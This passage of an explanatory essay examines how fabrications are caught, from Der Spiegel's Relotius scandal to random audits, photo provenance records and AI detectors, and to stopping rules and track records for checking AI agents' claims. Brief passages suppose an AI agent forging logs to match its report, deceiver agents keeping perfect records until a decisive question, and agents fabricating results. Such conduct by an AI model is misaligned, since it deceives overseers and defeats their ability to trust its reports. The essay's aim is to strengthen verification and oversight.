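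*Der Spiegel*'s checkers did an enormous amount of work, but they did not contact the people in its stories. According to Digiday, a 2008 University of Hamburg paper counted 1,153 corrections by the checkers in a single issue. But ayjay, in *advice for Der Spiegel*, points out a contradiction in the magazine's own account of the scandal. Fichtner wrote that checkers review every fact, but then that the magazine relies on trust in the reporter for reporting on the ground, which is where Relotius put his inventions.

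Asking interviewees to approve their quotations, a common practice in Germany, might have caught Relotius. Klaus Brinkbäumer, then editor-in-chief, had wondered why a woman of nearly 100 living in America commented on German party politics in one of the interviews. He told the commission, according to its report in Der Spiegel, that he should have asked for her approval. He hadn't, partly because the text raised doubts about her memory, which made the interview seem candid.

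The magazine adopted stricter rules after the scandal. Fehrle, a former member of the commission, describes them three years later in *The shock*. Reporters must document their research more fully and in a form that others can verify. An ombuds office, made up of the head of the legal department, a fact-checker and the head of news, follows up tips about suspect articles.

The documentation rule makes fabrication more work because the writer also has to invent the supporting material. Stephen Glass did that, so the files help only if a checker uses them to contact someone other than the writer. The ombuds office addresses a different weakness, which is that authors could handle complaints about their own work. In July 2018, a reader who suspected that Relotius had invented an article about the American death penalty sent him a copy with the doubtful passages marked. He replied the next day,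 apparently grateful, and persuaded her, partly because he wrote for *Der Spiegel*. He also pressed the letters page not to print criticism. The ombuds office receives complaints directly, so the author doesn't control them, although all three of its members work for the magazine.

Nobody seems to have measured whether these reforms work. Fehrle thinks a case like Relotius's is practically impossible if staff follow the rules, but adds that a pessimist would say only that faking has become much harder. The pessimist's version is easier to defend, since a fall in exposed hoaxes could mean that fabrication is either rarer or better hidden. The strongest measurements come from AI pipelines, where checks at every handover removed most of the planted errors that would otherwise have survived, but those checks had access to the right answers.

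### Auditing a random sample

Few organisations can check every item against its source, but they can pick some at random and check those thoroughly. Suppose a publisher audits 5 percent of its articles, and an audit catches a fabrication 80 percent of the time. The chance of catching any one invented article is 0.05 × 0.80, or 4 percent. If a writer invents forty articles, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.96^40, or about 80 percent.

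This calculation treats each audit as an independent chance to expose a fabricator, but some fabricators may know how to fool the auditors every time. The last column of the table shows the results if an audit always exposes four fabricators in five and never exposes the fifth.

| Invented articles | Chance of catching at least one, if audits are independent | Chance if one fabricator in five always fools the auditors |
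|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 10 | 34% | 32% |
| 40 | 80% | 70% |
| 100 | 98% | 80% |

Audits deter serial fabricators because the risk of being caught grows with every article, and because one discovery leads editors to recheck the rest, as *Der Spiegel* did with everything Relotius had written. Someone who needs only one fabrication, such as a forged safety test before a product launch, has a 96% chance of getting away with it, and even an audit that catches it may come after the launch.

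An organisation can improve these odds by checking every critical item and sampling 5 percent of the others. If 20 items in 1,000 are critical, this takes 69 audits instead of 50 and raises the chance of catching a critical fabrication from 4 to 80 percent. However, somebody has to recognise the critical items in advance. A minor figure that many later reports come to depend on would still have only a 5 percent chance of being audited.

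Audits also deter only fabricators who know about them and fear the consequences, and an AI agent may do neither. Auditing its work is still useful, because one invented result gives overseers a reason to recheck everything else the same model has produced.

### Records that travel with a picture

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose supporters include Adobe, OpenAI, Amazon and several newsrooms, maintains a leading standard that helps auditors trace where a photograph came from. A compatible camera attaches a cryptographically protected record, called a manifest, to each picture, and editing software records later changes in the manifest.

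An intact manifest shows where a picture came from and how people handled it, but not whether the caption is true. Schellmann and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a missile fragment outside a school. A manifest could show that a camera took the picture, but reporters at *The New York Times* still had to ask experts where the fragment came from. A photograph of a staged scene would also get a valid manifest. The standard mainly catches generated or altered pictures that someone presents as originals.

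The manifest recording a photograph's history often fails to reach the reader. At one newsroom, the software for importing photographs stripped the manifests until staff persuaded the supplier to fix it. The newsroom's publishing system still doesn't support them, so they are lost before publication. Readers have to take the newsroom's word for the picture's history, which the manifest was meant to make unnecessary. Schellmann and Kshirsagar (2026), in *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*, report that another established news organisation declined to use the standard because it regarded its name as its credential and thought a second credential might weaken the first.

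Manifests can also endanger people. They may reveal where a reporter met an anonymous source, or help a hostile government track a photographer. Newsrooms therefore give some photographers cameras that don't create them. As a result, "the most dangerous reporting arrives looking the least verified". A missing manifest is only weak evidence of forgery. If one genuine photograph in ten has a manifest and no fake does, a missing one lowers the odds that the picture is genuine by only 10%.

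AI detectors examine the content and need no record. *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication* (Ponsford, 2026) reports a survey of more than 200 publishers, editors and journalists, in which 64 percent said their publication had no reliable way to check for unauthorised AI use. Press Gazette's tool warns editors inside their publishing software when text or images show signs of AI. It checks whether AI was used, not whether the content is true, so it could flag an accurate article that AI helped to write and would pass anything Glass invented and wrote himself.

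Detectors are also better at exposing fakes than at confirming what is real. Schellmann and Kshirsagar write that in July 2026, detection tools identified a fake photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell on life support by its invisible watermark. When his office released a real photograph, none of the tools could prove it was genuine.

### Accepting a claim only after enough checks

An organiser who looks up random requirements of a conference schedule still has to decide how many passed checks are enough. Zhang and colleagues propose a rule. The organiser fixes the claim and the records in advance, chooses δ, the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim, and starts with a score of 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/r, where

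r = 1 − c(1 − q)

Here q is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the organiser does the check correctly, and c is the lowest chance that she does it correctly. She accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ. If a check fails, or her time runs out first, she doesn't accept it.

The chance that she ever accepts a false claim is then at most δ, regardless of what the model outputs. When a claim is false, each check either multiplies the score by 1/r, with probability at most r, or reduces it to zero, so the score never rises on average. Since it starts at 1, its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, which corresponds to a δ of 5 percent.

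The number of checks needed can be impractical. For a schedule with 100 requirements, an organiser who checks correctly 90 percent of the time needs 332 passed checks to reach a δ of 5 percent. She would do better to go through all 100 requirements once. She could also wrongly reject a correct schedule, since she has practically no chance of completing 332 checks without a mistake.

The method works much better when each check is likely to expose an error. Suppose a model claims that multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, gives C. The reviewer picks a random list t of zeros and ones and compares A(Bt) with Ct. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, five such checks accept a wrong C at most 3.3 percent of the time and a right one at least 91 percent of the time. A reviewer who multiplies the matrices in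 full could accept a wrong C 6.2 percent of the time, because they may make mistakes. But the reviewer's error rates are assumptions, and if the full multiplication were somewhat easier, it would meet the 5 percent target too.

Nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out such checks. An average wouldn't be enough, because the value of c has to hold even when a model's presentation makes its answers hard to check. The records also have to be accurate. If the agent in the refund case could have forged a log to match its report, comparing the two would have exposed nothing.

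The limit δ applies only to one review of one claim. If an agent submits 20 false claims, each with an independent 5 percent chance of being accepted, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one gets through. The share of accepted claims that are false can also be much higher than δ. If 900 of 1,000 claims are false, and the procedure accepts 5 percent of those and 90 percent of the true ones, it accepts 135 claims, and a third of them are false.

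Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one model questioned another and decided for itself, without the scoring rule, when to accept an answer. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct initial answers and 15 percent of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25 percent of the correct answers and 32 percent of the wrong ones, so its approval was no evidence of correctness. As with a critic or a judge, anyone who plans to rely on such a reviewer should first test it on equally difficult questions with known answers.

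### Track records that someone can spend

When checking takes a lot of work, people rely on whoever has been right before. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) builds this habit into AI agents. An agent first sees how its peers answered five earlier questions and writes a profile of their reliability. It then answers a new question using the profile and the peers' new answers, without the history. The researchers separated the two steps because small models that saw everything at once learned little from the history and relied mainly on the current answers.

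In one test, one peer always gave the right answer and three others argued for wrong ones. Peer profiles raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on 90 questions from 84.4 to 97.8 percent. When the researchers made the peer with the good record wrong and a peer with a bad record right, the model's accuracy fell by more than 40 percent. The history of peers' answers also doesn't include the correct ones, so the agent must judge past answers itself and may come to favour peers that share its mistakes.

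Zhou and colleagues warn about relying on peers that later fail or become compromised. A patient deceiver is even harder to guard against, because it loses little by answering honestly until the question that matters. Suppose 90 of 100 agents are honest and right 98 percent of the time, while the other 10 answer perfectly until they are ready to deceive. After 50 questions, about 33 honest agents and all 10 deceivers still have perfect records. Deceivers make up 23 percent of the agents with perfect records, compared with 10 percent of the whole group.

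Track records help screen out careless agents and people, but only if someone checks them. In 2014 the Swiss magazine *NZZ Folio* had to correct an article by Relotius about a Finnish hair salon and stopped working with him. *Der Spiegel*'s commission noted that a search would have turned this up before the magazine hired him. But important claims should be checked even when the source has a spotless record.

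### One central checker or many rivals

*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues against having a single AI system do much of this checking for everyone, because its builders would be reasoning in a circle. They can't know that the claims it flags are false without knowing that its method is reliable, and they can't know that its method is reliable without knowing that those claims are false. Expert consensus is little help, since experts sometimes agree for practical reasons, and the facts they will never revise are seldom in dispute. The paper favors letting journalists, podcasters and campaign groups contest one another's claims in public, with AI as only one participant.

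The argument is strong for disputed judgments, such as whether a true statistic about vaccines is misleading, but much weaker for fabrications. Whether Isabel Allende wrote a particular novel doesn't depend on anyone's politics, so the builders of a checker can test it by planting invented books among real ones and counting how many it catches.

Public contest also faces what the paper calls the symmetry problem. Dishonest intermediaries can imitate whatever honest ones do to win trust. The paper concedes that there is usually no neutral way to tell them apart, but holds that pretending to have one would be worse. Schellmann and colleagues describe a benefit and a risk of Community Notes, which let users of a social network attach corrections to posts. Research suggests that the notes can slow the spread of a false post, but trolls can also use them to "verify" falsehoods.

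Suppose the same fabrication reaches 50 newsrooms. A shared checker that misses 5 percent of fabrications will usually keep it out of all 50, but when the checker fails, all 50 may print it. If each newsroom checks independently and misses 20 percent, about ten will print it, but about 40 will know it is false. Central checking lets fewer fabrications into print on average, while separate checking makes exposure almost certain. That advantage disappears if the newsrooms all consult the same source, or if they keep their doubts private, as the editors who asked about Victoria Goldiee did. A shared checker seems best for routine questions, such as whether a book exists, as long as editors remain free to check further and contradict it in public.

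### What distrust costs

Every check takes time and money, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how common fabrications are and how much harm they do. If one claim in 100 is fabricated, and a £40 check on every claim catches 80 percent of fabrications, each fabrication caught costs £5,000. That is worth paying to catch a fabricated safety test result, but not a fabricated remark about wall paint.

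Checking can also expose people who spoke in confidence. One editor can learn a source's name and speak to her privately, but everyone else must then trust the editor. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof avoids both problems by convincing someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Zhang and colleagues prove that their stopping rule keeps an exchange zero-knowledge if it already was, but they don't construct such an exchange for a language model.

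Checks can also damage working relationships. Fehrle writes that the reporters' department at *Der Spiegel* misread mutual checking as mistrust. Random audits may be easier to accept, because a reporter whose article is chosen by chance has no reason to feel accused.

Readers can become too suspicious as well. Schellmann and colleagues describe the "liar's dividend", the advantage gained by dismissing a genuine report as fake. The accusation takes almost no effort and doesn't have to be true, and constant warnings about fabrication probably make the accusation more believable. Some newsrooms now publish a note on how they reported a story, with links to the original documents. The note can show readers which claims somebody checked and which they must still take on trust.
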